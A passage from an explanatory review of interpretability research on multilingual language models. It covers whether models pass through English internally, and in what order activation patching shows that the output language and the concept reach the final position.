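$$\text{sim}(M(x), M(x')) > \text{sim}(M(x), M(y)).$$

A similarity score means little without the comparison with $y$, because vectors in a model can all be fairly similar for reasons unrelated to meaning.

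Second, if one language dominates the training data, the shared space should lie closest to that language's output tokens. This corresponds to the English bias that Wendler and colleagues proposed, and the logit lens can detect it.

Wu and colleagues tested the first part on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They used Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training data is relatively balanced across many languages. In all four models, the internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

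The second part of the study tested Llama 3 on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. From layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token itself, which shows that the effect isn't confined to lists of quoted words. In Baichuan-2 the pattern was reversed, and English text passed through a phase in which Chinese tokens dominated. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

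BLOOM therefore had similar vectors for translations, and the lens showed no sign that it passed through the words of a dominant language. This suggests that a model can give translations similar vectors without using a pivot language. It does not show that Llama 2 does so, because a model trained mostly on English may have learned a different method.

The researchers also found English words in places where a detour through English seems unnecessary. When Llama 2 processed a comma in a Python list, its middle layers favoured "and" over the token that came next. In a model that accepts images, the vectors for parts of a plain red image were sometimes closest to the word "red". Models may put all of this into English words, but the lens would also produce these results if it returned the nearest available word for a nonverbal representation.

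### Steering with English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend the view that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space centred on English. They object that Wendler and colleagues tested single words in a format with one correct answer. They had four models write 720 sentences each instead, and checked for each word whether its English equivalent appeared in the lens's readings. For Mandarin, the share of words for which it did was:

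| Model | Training languages | Mandarin words with an English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share falls as the number of training languages rises. But the four models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Schut and colleagues point out that the number of languages does not readily explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, since both models were trained on plenty of text in those languages.

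Whether a word appeared in English first also depended on its type. Nouns and verbs often did, while articles and prepositions seldom did in Llama and Aya. For example, when Llama wrote a French passage about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but not the English equivalents of "du" and "le". A model that wrote an English sentence internally and then translated it would presumably have needed the articles and prepositions as well.

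They then intervened in the models by steering, which means adding a vector to the internal state while the model writes:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v^{(j)}$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength, and the vector $v^{(j)}$ is the difference between the model's states for two contrasting inputs, for example "love" minus "hate". Schut and colleagues used sentences in five languages to compute such vectors for 72 target words. Steering succeeded if the model wrote a coherent sentence that contained the target word. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language and vectors from that language were available. Schut and colleagues conclude that the space is not universal, because in a universal space vectors from every language should work equally well.

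In a similar experiment, Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text with the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad", or for the corresponding words in the language of the text. The English vectors worked about as well as the Spanish and Chinese ones, usually with little loss of fluency.

In both experiments, a vector computed in English can change what a model writes in another language, which is hard to explain if the model has a wholly separate representation for each language. An advantage for English, such as Schut and colleagues found, is evidence against a space that treats all languages alike, but not against the concept space of Wendler and colleagues, which is biased towards English by definition. A simpler explanation for the advantage may be that these models were trained on far more English than any other language, so English sentences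 give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

Another of their experiments does point to a shared component. They asked a model for a country's capital in English and in another language, then blended its states for the two questions. As they varied the proportions, the language of the answer changed, but the model remained about as accurate as it was in each language separately. It answered in English more often than in the other language, so here too the fact was shared, with a bias toward English.

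### Neurons that several languages share

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked at the models' parameters instead. They call a row or column of a parameter matrix a neuron, and count it as related to a language if removing it noticeably changes the model's output vector for text in that language. They identified these neurons for six languages (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German) in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They call neurons related to all six languages "shared" and the remaining neurons for each language "exclusive", although an exclusive neuron could still be related to five of the six. Each group makes up roughly 0.3 per cent of a model's neurons.

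For each language $\ell$, they compared the importance of the two groups by removing each in turn:

$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, N_{\text{shared}}}{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}}$$

$\Delta\text{PPL}$ is the resulting increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and $N$ is the number of neurons removed. A value of 1 means a shared neuron matters as much as an exclusive one. In older models such as the first Llama and Qwen1.5, the two kinds mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. Removing the same number of neurons at random had little effect in any language.

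Chen and colleagues infer that newer models increasingly work in a space that isn't specific to any language. Because their experiment intervenes on the shared neurons, it shows that the model needs them, but not what they do. A neuron that keeps the model's internal values within a workable range would be shared and important without representing any concept. A model that translated everything into English would also have shared neurons, because text in all six languages would pass through the same English-processing parts. The finding is therefore evidence against separate processing for each language, but it doesn't settle whether the shared processing is in English.

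### How much depends on the lens

Two papers from 2026 repeat the basic observation in other models. *OpenSeal* follows the Chinese cloze task through the training of a model for Southeast Asian languages. It reports that English led clearly at about layer 24 at successive stages of training, and that the probability of English was generally lower in a model with multilingual training data than in one trained only on parallel texts. *Language Defaults Before Content* describes a default to English and the Latin script that begins around the middle layers and appears both in patching experiments and through the lens.

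Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked instead whether other methods find English in the same vectors. They applied three methods to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and one that ignores output tokens. For each layer, the third method learns which region each language's vectors usually occupy, then estimates which language's region a new vector belongs to.

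On exam-style questions in languages other than English, the logit lens consistently gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. The gap between the logit lens and the region-based method was especially clear in Llama 3.1. From roughly halfway to three quarters of the way through the layers, the lens gave more weight to English, while the region-based method already gave more to the language of the question. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both methods gave English little weight in the late layers. Further training on instructions, which often uses mostly English data, made little difference to any of the estimates.

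The disagreement does not mean that the logit lens is wrong, since the two methods measure different things. A vector can lie among those of French sentences and still give the highest scores to English tokens. The region-based method is also biased, because it learns from text in each language and is likely to pick up traces of the input language. The tuned lens is biased towards the output language, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. Nobody has an independent record of which language a vector is "in", and Bayazit and colleagues accept that they can't say which method is closest to the truth.

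## Does the model settle the output language or the concept first?

To translate the German word "Buch" into Italian, a model has to determine both the output language, Italian, and the concept, BOOK. The prediction depends only on the vector at the last position, so information about both has to reach that vector. Dumas and colleagues used activation patching on the smallest Llama 2 and found that the output language arrived about four layers before the concept.

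Their source prompt translated BOOK from German into Italian, and their target prompt translated LEMON from French into Chinese. They patched the vector at the final quotation mark, at one layer at a time from 0 to 31, and measured the probability of both concepts in both output languages. For BOOK and LEMON, the pattern is:

| Patched layer | Favoured answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
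|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon") | target prompt | target prompt |
| about 12–16 | "limone" (Italian for "lemon") | target prompt | source prompt |
| about 17–31 | "libro" (Italian for "book") | source prompt | source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the patch does not change the answer. The copied vector contains nothing about Italian or BOOK that affects the output, and the later layers take Chinese and LEMON from the target prompt. From about layer 17, the copied vector already contains both the language and the concept, so the target run gives the source prompt's answer. Between these layers, the model produces "limone", Italian for "lemon", which is wrong for both prompts.

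That mixed answer reveals the order. Suppose the output language reaches the last position at layer $a$ and the concept reaches it at layer $b$. After a patch at layer $j$, the model should use

- the source prompt's output language if $j \ge a$, and the target prompt's otherwise;
- the source prompt's concept if $j \ge b$, and the target prompt's otherwise.

If $a$ is smaller than $b$, patches between the two layers combine Italian with LEMON and give "limone". If $b$ is smaller than $a$, they combine Chinese with BOOK and give 书 ("book"). If $a$ equals $b$, neither mixture appears. Dumas and colleagues saw the first mixture but not the second.

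The argument assumes that later layers do not take the output language from the prompt again. If they did, the output would revert to Chinese, the language in the target prompt. The target prompt contains no Italian, so the copied vector must have specified Italian in some form. Dumas and colleagues suggest that it may contain a function vector, an internal state that makes a model perform a particular task on whatever input the prompt supplies. Here the task would be to answer in Italian.

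The result concerns only the last position in the prompt. The model may have represented BOOK at the position of "Buch" many layers earlier, before moving that information to the end. The order also doesn't show whether the model retrieves a general concept of a book or a specifically German one. Dumas and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment by averaging a concept's vectors across languages.

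### What the vector contains before and after the switch

To examine the early layers, Dumas and colleagues replaced the source prompt with prompts that made no sense as translations. One version kept the layout but used random words and languages, so a German word for "cat" might appear next to an Italian word for "dog", followed by a Japanese word for "owl" and a Hindi word for "sun". The model can't infer an output language from such a prompt, but copying the prompt's last vector into the French-to-Chinese prompt didn't harm the translation up to layer 11. Up to that layer, the vector seems to contain nothing specific to the translation.

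The patched vector does contain some information about the prompt's layout. When the source prompt had no example pairs, only a label and an opening quotation mark, patching lowered the probability of the right answer from layer 4 onward. When the researchers kept the random pairs but replaced the quotation marks with "@", patching lowered that probability in the earliest layers but had little effect between layers 5 and 11. They conclude that the vector at first mainly represents the quotation mark, then becomes a more general marker for where the answer goes. Shuffling the characters of the source prompt removed most of this shared structure, and the probability of the right answer fell very low, though to their surprise it did not reach zero.

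For the later layers, they used the Patchscope method, which inserts a saved vector into an unrelated prompt and lets the model put it into words. Their prompt repeated items such as "king" and "1135", so the model only had to repeat what it was given. Since this prompt does not mention books or Italian, "libro" could come only from the inserted vector. The model began to produce the source prompt's answer when the vector came from layer 16 or later, which agrees with the main experiment.

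In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the probability of the "limone" type of answer rose less than in Llama 2 7B. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these models work out the language and the concept in layers that overlap more. But the published curves average over 200 pairs, so a low peak could also mean that the order is clear for some words and absent for others.

### Word order, then language, then concept

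*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses short phrases to test whether the model settles the language or the concept first, and adds a third element, the word order of the output. In French most adjectives follow the noun, and in Dutch they precede it. The target prompt translates "I saw the green car" into French and stops after "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture" (car). The source prompt translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch and stops after "Ik zag de", so the next word should be "rode" (red).

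In Llama 3 8B, the patched model's answer changed in three steps. From layer 14 it was "verte", the French for "green". The model put the adjective first, as in Dutch, but still answered in French about a green car. From layer 17 the answer was "groene", the Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it was "rode", the Dutch for "red".

The study used three models and three kinds of construction: adjectives with nouns, whole clauses, and verbs such as "must" with an infinitive. In all nine combinations, the output language changed at an earlier layer than the concept. Word order changed before language in eight, and in the ninth the two changed at the same layer. The evidence for a separate word-order step is weaker than for the other two. Patches that changed only the word order raised the probability of the expected word by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing in the smallest model, mGPT. The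 comparison also uses the layer where each effect was largest, which may be well after the effect began.

These results make Llama 3 look more like Llama 2 than its small "limone" peak suggested. They are also consistent with the English words that the logit lens finds in the middle layers. When Llama 3 translated "roten Apfel" (red apple) from German into French, those layers favoured "apple" over "red", although English and German both put the adjective first. The model had apparently adopted French word order while its vectors were still closest to English words.

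### Recalling a fact

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of patch to sentences such as "The capital of France is". Each sentence has a subject (France) and a relation (capital of), and the model has to supply the object (Paris). They tested two models that generate text from left to right, XGLM and EuroLLM, and used only facts that the model got right without a patch. The source prompt was always in English.

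They changed two of the three elements at a time:

| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Mixed answer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relation and subject | The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | the vector contains the relation but not yet the object |
| language and subject | France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin, in English | the vector contains the language but not yet the object |
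| language and relation | France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París, in Spanish | the vector contains the relation but not yet the language |

When the English and Russian prompts had different subjects, EuroLLM named the target prompt's object in English in 63.5 per cent of cases and the source prompt's object in Russian in only 4.6 per cent. The language therefore reached the last position before the object did. When the prompts had different relations instead, EuroLLM followed the English prompt's relation but answered in Russian in 61.7 per cent of cases, and followed the Russian prompt's relation but answered in English in 9.3 per cent. The relation therefore arrived first, followed by the language and then the object.

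The same order held for most of the other languages, though less reliably. XGLM produced the two mixtures equally often for Ukrainian, but there were only 35 cases, and Ukrainian was missing from its training data. EuroLLM slightly reversed the order for Vietnamese, which was also missing from its training data.

Both groups present this as a disagreement, and Dumas and colleagues describe the order as the opposite of the one they found in translation. How far the results conflict depends on which parts of the two tasks one compares. A translation prompt also has a relation, "is translated as", but it is the same in every prompt that Dumas and colleagues compared, so their patches could not show when it arrived. Fierro and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the last vector as a function vector, which in the translation experiment would represent the task of translating. If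 LEMON corresponds to the object of a fact, the studies agree, because in both the model settles the language before the answer.

Factual recall still differs from translation. "Capital of" is part of what a sentence means, so in factual recall some of the meaning reaches the last position before the output language does. This may be because a translation prompt names the output language in a label just before the answer, while a sentence about France only implies it by being in Spanish. The difference could also arise because the studies used different models. Running both tasks on the same model with matched concepts would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

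The network's design matters too. Fierro and colleagues also tested mT5, in which an encoder processes the whole input before a decoder generates the answer. There, the relation and the language reached the last position at about the same layers, and Spanish answers like "París" were rare. They suggest this happens because every decoder layer has access to the encoder's finished output. In a left-to-right model, the vectors at earlier positions keep changing from layer to layer, so the last position may receive each piece of information when it becomes most useful.

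The output language does not come first in every task, since a concept taken from a picture seems to be settled before the language. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the components that read the image return a concept that does not depend on the language of the question, and that late layers then put it into that language. In a related experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B saw a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and answered questions such as which letter was inside the star. Activations patched from a source run into the last position of a target run had almost no effect up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29, they made the model read the target image's letter from the panel that the source run had selected, and from layer 30 they carried over the source run's letter itself. As in factual recall, information about what to retrieve reached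 the last position before the retrieved letter did.

### Whole sentences

Qian and Scherrer, in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), extended the method to sentence translation and reading comprehension. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They took the source prompt from the direction that succeeded and the target prompt from the one that failed. Because the sentence meant the same in both prompts, they could vary the languages without changing the content.

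They compared 22 pairs of translation directions in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. In seven pairs, the two prompts had the same output language, so a patch could improve only the content. In nine, only the output languages differed, and in six, both the input and output languages differed. They patched only the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the output language, one layer at a time. The model then wrote the whole translation.

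A better translation after a patch could mean that the copied vector supplied the content of the sentence. It could also mean that the vector supplied something any successful translation would have, such as a signal to write in English. Qian and Scherrer used four kinds of donor, as they call the vector that goes into the target run, to distinguish these:

| Donor | How they obtained it | What it can supply |
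|---|---|---|
| matched | from the successful translation of the same sentence | the right content and general signals |
| shuffled | from the successful translation of another sentence | the wrong content and general signals |
| mean | the average over all successful translations in the pair | mainly general signals |
| difference | the average for successful prompts minus that for unsuccessful ones, added to the target run's own vector | a single direction common to all sentences |

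When all four donors have the same effect, the content of the sentence cannot be the cause. The vector must contain something about that particular sentence when the matched donor does better than the shuffled one.

#### English at layers 15 and 16

In six of the pairs, the source prompt's output language was English and the target prompt's was another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the patched translations against the correct English ones with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled donor. The other two donors produced similar gains.

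The model switched to English whether or not the vector came from the right sentence. The difference donor is the same vector added for every sentence, so the switch behaves like a movement in a single direction. Between 68 and 94 per cent of the translations were in English, depending on the pair.

These patches came from prompts that specified English output, so alone they show only that the vector contained this instruction. Qian and Scherrer found better evidence that English is a default by applying the logit lens to unpatched runs. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, common English words such as articles and prepositions had a combined probability of 0.012 at layer 16. This rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The model thus moved towards English and then away from it, although the prompt specified Norwegian.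 But English was also the input language, so some of this might be a trace of the sentence being translated.

#### Content at layer 17

In the seven pairs with the same output language, the matched donor began to help at layer 17, where it raised the chrF++ score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. The improvement was small because the translations were already in the right language. But the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to more than 4 at layer 17, which suggests that the vector now contained the content of its own sentence.

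The reading test gave a clearer result. Gemma answered questions about a passage by choosing from options A to D. Qian and Scherrer selected items that it answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, then copied the last vector from the correct run into the incorrect one. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it stayed near 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

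The content appears at layer 17 in both tasks, which suggests that the timing is not specific to translation. Qian and Scherrer say that the English default also comes before the content in the reading test. The accuracy figures cannot show this, because the answers are letters from A to D, which have no output language.

#### The specific language near layer 24

When the source prompt specified an output language other than English, the switch usually came later, at layers 22 to 24, and was less reliable. At best, patches changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44 per cent of cases and from Khmer to Hindi in 42 per cent. They seldom worked between closely related languages, succeeding in 12 per cent of cases from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian.

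The logit lens showed output languages in other scripts emerging at a similar layer. In translations from English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens was 0.10 or less up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24.

In this account, the model chooses its language in two steps. It first leans towards English, or more generally towards well-resourced languages in the Latin script. The content becomes available one layer later, and the model settles on the output language several layers after that.

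The same order appeared in two larger models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific output language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

A gap of one layer is small. In Llama it is also blurred, because the patch's effect on the language grew gradually from layer 10 to layer 13, and at layer 13 the matched donor already had a slight but statistically significant advantage over the shuffled one. The late event is separated from the content much more clearly than the English default is.

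### Looking for the language signal among sparse features

Qian and Scherrer also asked whether a few identifiable parts of the vector cause the switch to English. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each represents one recognisable thing, such as text in Swedish.

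For each layer, they took the difference $r$ between the average vectors of the successful and unsuccessful prompts, and calculated how much of it the top $k$ features could reproduce:

$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta} \lVert r - X_k \beta \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The columns of $X_k$ are the directions of the $k$ features, and $\beta$ contains the weights that combine them most accurately. A value of 1 means the features reproduce $r$ exactly, and 0 means they reproduce none of it.

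With 50 features, the value for the English pairs was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and rose again to 0.76 at layer 17. The features described the difference worst at the layers where the difference switched the model to English. Using 100 features hardly helped. Qian and Scherrer then selected three to seven hand-checked features per layer, and added those for English, removed those for the other language, or did both. At most 5 per cent of the outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention, compared with 76 to 97 per cent for the matched, mean and difference donors.

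Closely related languages gave the reverse result. At layers 24 and 25, a set of 50 features reproduced 91 to 95 per cent of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing those features did not change the output language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a signal can be easy to describe with a few features and still have no effect at the position where it is found. But the failure is weak evidence against the features, since even copying the entire vector at layer 24 switched the language of only 6 or 7 per cent of these outputs. The model may store the choice between such languages at other positions, such as the name of the output language.

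The features were more informative about content. Removing the features specific to a sentence from the matched donor improved the patched translations into English by 4.60 points at layer 16, but worsened them by 3.58 points at layer 17 and 18.48 at layer 28. Details of the sentence were a hindrance before layer 17 and necessary from then on, which supports the patching result for when the model settles the content.

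Only the results for Gemma are dependable, because its autoencoders reproduced the original vectors with 90 to 96 per cent fidelity. For Qwen, fidelity was 45 to 73 per cent. Features again failed to switch Qwen to English, but they may have missed the relevant part of the vector. For Llama, fidelity was 26 to 55 per cent, too low for Qian and Scherrer to attempt the test.

### Do the word and sentence results agree?

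In both kinds of experiment, information about the output language reaches the last position before the content does. Further evidence for a late language-specific stage comes from *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models represent facts independently of language through most of their layers and move to a specific language only in the final ones. Errors in that last step often explain why a model gets a fact wrong in one language and right in others.

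The studies disagree about how specific the early signal is. If the vector copied into Llama 2 had only a general leaning towards English or the Latin script, the patched model should have written "lemon" instead of "limone", since nothing in the target prompt pointed to Italian. Likewise, "groene" shows that the vector from Llama 3 specified Dutch at layer 17, two layers before the concept. But in the nearly identical Llama 3.1, Qian and Scherrer place the choice of a specific language at layer 24, ten layers after the content.

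Differences in how the researchers measured the output may explain much of this. In the experiments with words and phrases, they measured only the next token. Qian and Scherrer altered one vector before the first word and judged the language of a whole sentence. Every later word also depended on the rest of the prompt, which still named the original output language. A specific but weak signal might change the first word but not the later ones. A signal for English would be more likely to last, because these models tend towards English anyway.

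The estimated layer also depends on the language pair. The late estimate of layer 24 for Gemma and Llama comes from pairs like Nynorsk and Swedish, in which patches seldom worked at any layer. In Gemma, they worked for about 18 of that pair's 148 sentences (12 per cent). With so few successes, the estimate may reflect when a patch can overcome the rest of the prompt more than when the model chooses between the languages. The Khmer pairs are stronger evidence for a late choice, since over 40 per cent of their outputs changed.

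On this reading, the model has information about the specific output language early, as Dumas and colleagues found, but its vectors do not move towards that language's words until much later. Scoring only the first token of Qian and Scherrer's patched translations would test this. If a Chinese word were already likely at layer 16 when the source prompt specified Chinese and the target prompt specified Khmer, the early signal would be more than a default to English.

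## Can one averaged representation of a concept be translated into any language?

When Dumas and colleagues patched the last position of the prompt, Llama 2 did not answer 书 (Chinese for "book"), which is the source prompt's concept in the target prompt's output language. The output language reaches the last position before the concept does, so a patch there can't transfer the concept without also transferring the language.

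They therefore moved the patch to the word to be translated. They wanted to know whether the model could take the concept from there without also taking the source prompt's output language, and whether an average of vectors from five languages would still represent the concept.

### Two hypotheses about translation

Dumas and colleagues had two explanations for their earlier results. The first, H1, is that the model represents concepts and languages independently. It infers the output language from the examples, identifies the concept, and, in its last layers, converts the concept into a word in that language. This requires one decoder for each output language, and each decoder works for any input language.

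Under H2, the model always represents a concept together with a language. When the input is German, for example, the model identifies the output language, then the input language and the German version of BOOK, and then uses a mechanism that translates from German into the output language. This requires a separate mechanism for every ordered pair of languages.

To make "independently" precise, Dumas and colleagues give an example of what the vectors might look like. Let $z_{C^{\ell}}$ be the vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell$. Under H1 it could be a sum of two parts:

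$$z_{C^{\ell}} = z_C + z_{\ell}, \qquad z_C \in U, \quad z_{\ell} \in U^{\perp}$$

$U$ is a subspace (a set of directions in the model's vector space), and $U^{\perp}$ contains all the directions at right angles to it. Replacing $z_{\ell}$ changes the language without changing the concept. Under H2 there is no such split, and changing the language also changes whatever identifies the concept.

Now average the vectors for one concept in $k$ languages. Under H1 each of them contains the same $z_C$, so

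$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Under H1, averaging keeps the concept at full strength and partly cancels the language parts. If five language parts have equal length and lie at right angles to one another, their average has $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45 per cent, of the length of each one. The model should therefore still be able to translate the averaged vector. Under H2, Dumas and colleagues expected the average to be an incoherent mixture that no translation mechanism could use properly.

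Here is an invented example of H1 with four numbers per vector, two for the concept and two for the language:

| Vector for BOOK | BOOK entry | LEMON entry | Language entry 1 | Language entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German "Buch" | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Spanish "libro" | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Russian "книга" | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A decoder that compares the first two entries chooses BOOK by 4 to 1 for every row, including the average.

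For H2, suppose that German and Spanish use the same two entries in opposite ways:

| | BOOK | LEMON |
|---|---|---|
| German | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Spanish | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Average | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

A German-to-Chinese mechanism can translate a representation with a large first entry as BOOK, while a Spanish-to-Chinese mechanism can translate it as LEMON. Both are correct for their own language. But the averaged representations of BOOK and LEMON are identical, so neither mechanism can distinguish the two concepts from their averages.

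### Patching the word itself

Dumas and colleagues began with a single source prompt. It contained solved German–Italian pairs and stopped at the word to be translated:

```
Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"
...
Deutsch: "Buch
```

Since information flows only forward, nothing after "Buch" could affect the vector they wanted. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Save the vector at the last token of "Buch" after layer $j$ and after every later layer.
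2. Run the target prompt, which translates "citron" (lemon) from French into Chinese.
3. At the last token of "citron", replace the vectors after layer $j$ and every later layer with the saved ones.
4. Leave the other positions alone, and measure the probability of the Chinese words for BOOK and LEMON.

In symbols, the patch sets

$$h_{\rho}^{(\alpha)}(T) = h_{-1}^{(\alpha)}(S) \qquad \text{for } \alpha = j, j+1, \dots, 31,$$

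where $\rho$ is the position of the last token of "citron" in the target prompt $T$, and $-1$ marks the last position of the shortened source prompt $S$. They replaced all the later layers because the concept seems to reach the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, and any layer they left alone might still have supplied LEMON.

When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a very high probability to the source concept in Chinese, 书 in this example. When it started at layer 16 or later, the model again predicted 柠檬, the Chinese for "lemon". By layer 16, the last position has stopped taking information from the word's position, so changing the word's vector no longer affects the translation.

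The result shows that the model can take BOOK from a German–Italian prompt and express it in Chinese, but it does not favour H1 over H2. A vector for the German version of BOOK would also produce 书 if the model passed it to a German-to-Chinese mechanism. Patching from layer 0 also replaces almost everything the model computes at that position, so it resembles typing "Buch" into the French prompt. Dumas and colleagues included this step mainly because a failure would have counted against both hypotheses.

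### Averaging five languages

To separate H1 from H2, they used five source prompts for the same concept, each with a different input language and a different output language. If their two lists of languages are in matching order, the prompts for BOOK were:

| Word at the end of the source prompt | Input language | Output language |
|---|---|---|
| "Buch" | German | Italian |
| "boek" | Dutch | Finnish |
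| 书 | Chinese | Spanish |
| "libro" | Spanish | Russian |
| "книга" | Russian | Korean |

The vector at the end of each prompt may contain some information about the output language, because the solved pairs have already shown it. Varying both languages helps to average out this information as well. The researchers computed a separate average for each layer and inserted the averages as before:

$$h_{\rho}^{(\alpha)}(T) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_{-1}^{(\alpha)}(S_i) \qquad \text{for } \alpha = j, \dots, 31.$$

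The target prompt was again a French-to-Chinese translation. Across 200 pairs of concepts, patches from layers 0 to 15 again produced the source concept in Chinese. The probability of the Chinese word for that concept was higher than with the single German prompt, although H2 had predicted a drop.

Dumas and colleagues compare the improvement to majority voting. Suppose BOOK scores 3 points higher than LEMON in the vector from each of four languages, and 2 points lower in the vector from a fifth. The fifth vector alone would give the wrong answer, but BOOK scores 2 points higher than LEMON in the average.

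This explanation relaxes the equation for H1. If $z_C$ were exactly the same in every language, averaging would have no errors in it to correct. The improvement therefore suggests that the concept part varies somewhat between languages, that the language parts interfere with translation, or both.

Averaging might also have helped by removing irrelevant traces that each prompt's solved pairs could leave in the vector for "Buch". If so, averaging prompts that all use the same two languages might help too. To check, the researchers averaged over five German–Italian prompts that ended in "Buch" but had different solved pairs. The probability of the source concept did not rise. They conclude that the extra languages supply information about the concept that extra examples in one language do not.

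Averaging across languages brought the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B, so the effect isn't limited to models that learned mostly from English.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The single-source result comes from German alone, and another of the five languages might have done as well as the average. The average also included Chinese, the target language, so a fifth of it came from the word that counted as correct, and the model might partly have copied that word.

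Körner and colleagues avoided the second problem when they repeated the experiment with EuroLLM-1.7B. For a French-to-English prompt, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages, so neither French nor English contributed. They patched from layer 10 onward and scored whole words. For most language pairs, the model translated at least as accurately with the averaged vector as without a patch, although part of the gain came from choosing a different sense of ambiguous words. An averaged vector can therefore be translated into a language that did not contribute to it.

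Körner and colleagues also tested patches in which the source and target prompts had the same two languages and only the concept differed. The model was no more accurate than in ordinary translation, and sometimes less so, particularly for languages with little training data. They infer that the patch does not completely overwrite the original concept. Other positions may have picked up information about the original word before layer 10. If patching lowers accuracy, an averaged representation that only matches ordinary translation has already made up for some of that loss.

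Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) also replicated the experiment with different writing systems in *RomanLens*, using Gemma 2 9B and five Indian languages: Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. They took concept vectors from words in the native script and from the same words in Latin letters, using one source language at a time and then an average of several. The probability of the source concept followed almost the same curve for both scripts. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, stayed below 0.01.

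So the vector the model uses depends little on how the word is written. But every source and target prompt in that experiment had Italian as its output language. The result supports a representation shared between scripts, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model can express the concept in a new language.

### Writing a definition from the averaged vector

A translation requires only one word, and Dumas and colleagues scored only its first token. They also tested whether a model could use the averaged vector to write a whole definition. Their prompts had this form:

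```
"apple": "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin"
...
"ant": "
```

Suppose the target prompt asks for an English definition of "lemon". The researchers replace the vectors at the last token of "lemon", at all layers, with averaged vectors for BOOK, and the model then continues the text. If the model can use the average, it should describe a book.

They obtained the averages in two ways. The first used source prompts that were translation prompts like those above, cut off at the word to be translated. The second used definition prompts in several languages, cut off at the word to be defined. The concepts were again picturable ones, with definitions from BabelNet.

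They compared the patched definitions with four others:

| Comparison | Text they scored for BOOK |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | a random BabelNet definition of BOOK |
| Prompting | the model's definition when the prompt contains "book" |
| Word patching | the model's definition when the prompt contains a foreign word for BOOK |
| Repeated word | the word "book" itself |

Despite its name, word patching edits the prompt's text, not the model's vectors. The repeated word shows how high a text can score by naming the concept without defining it.

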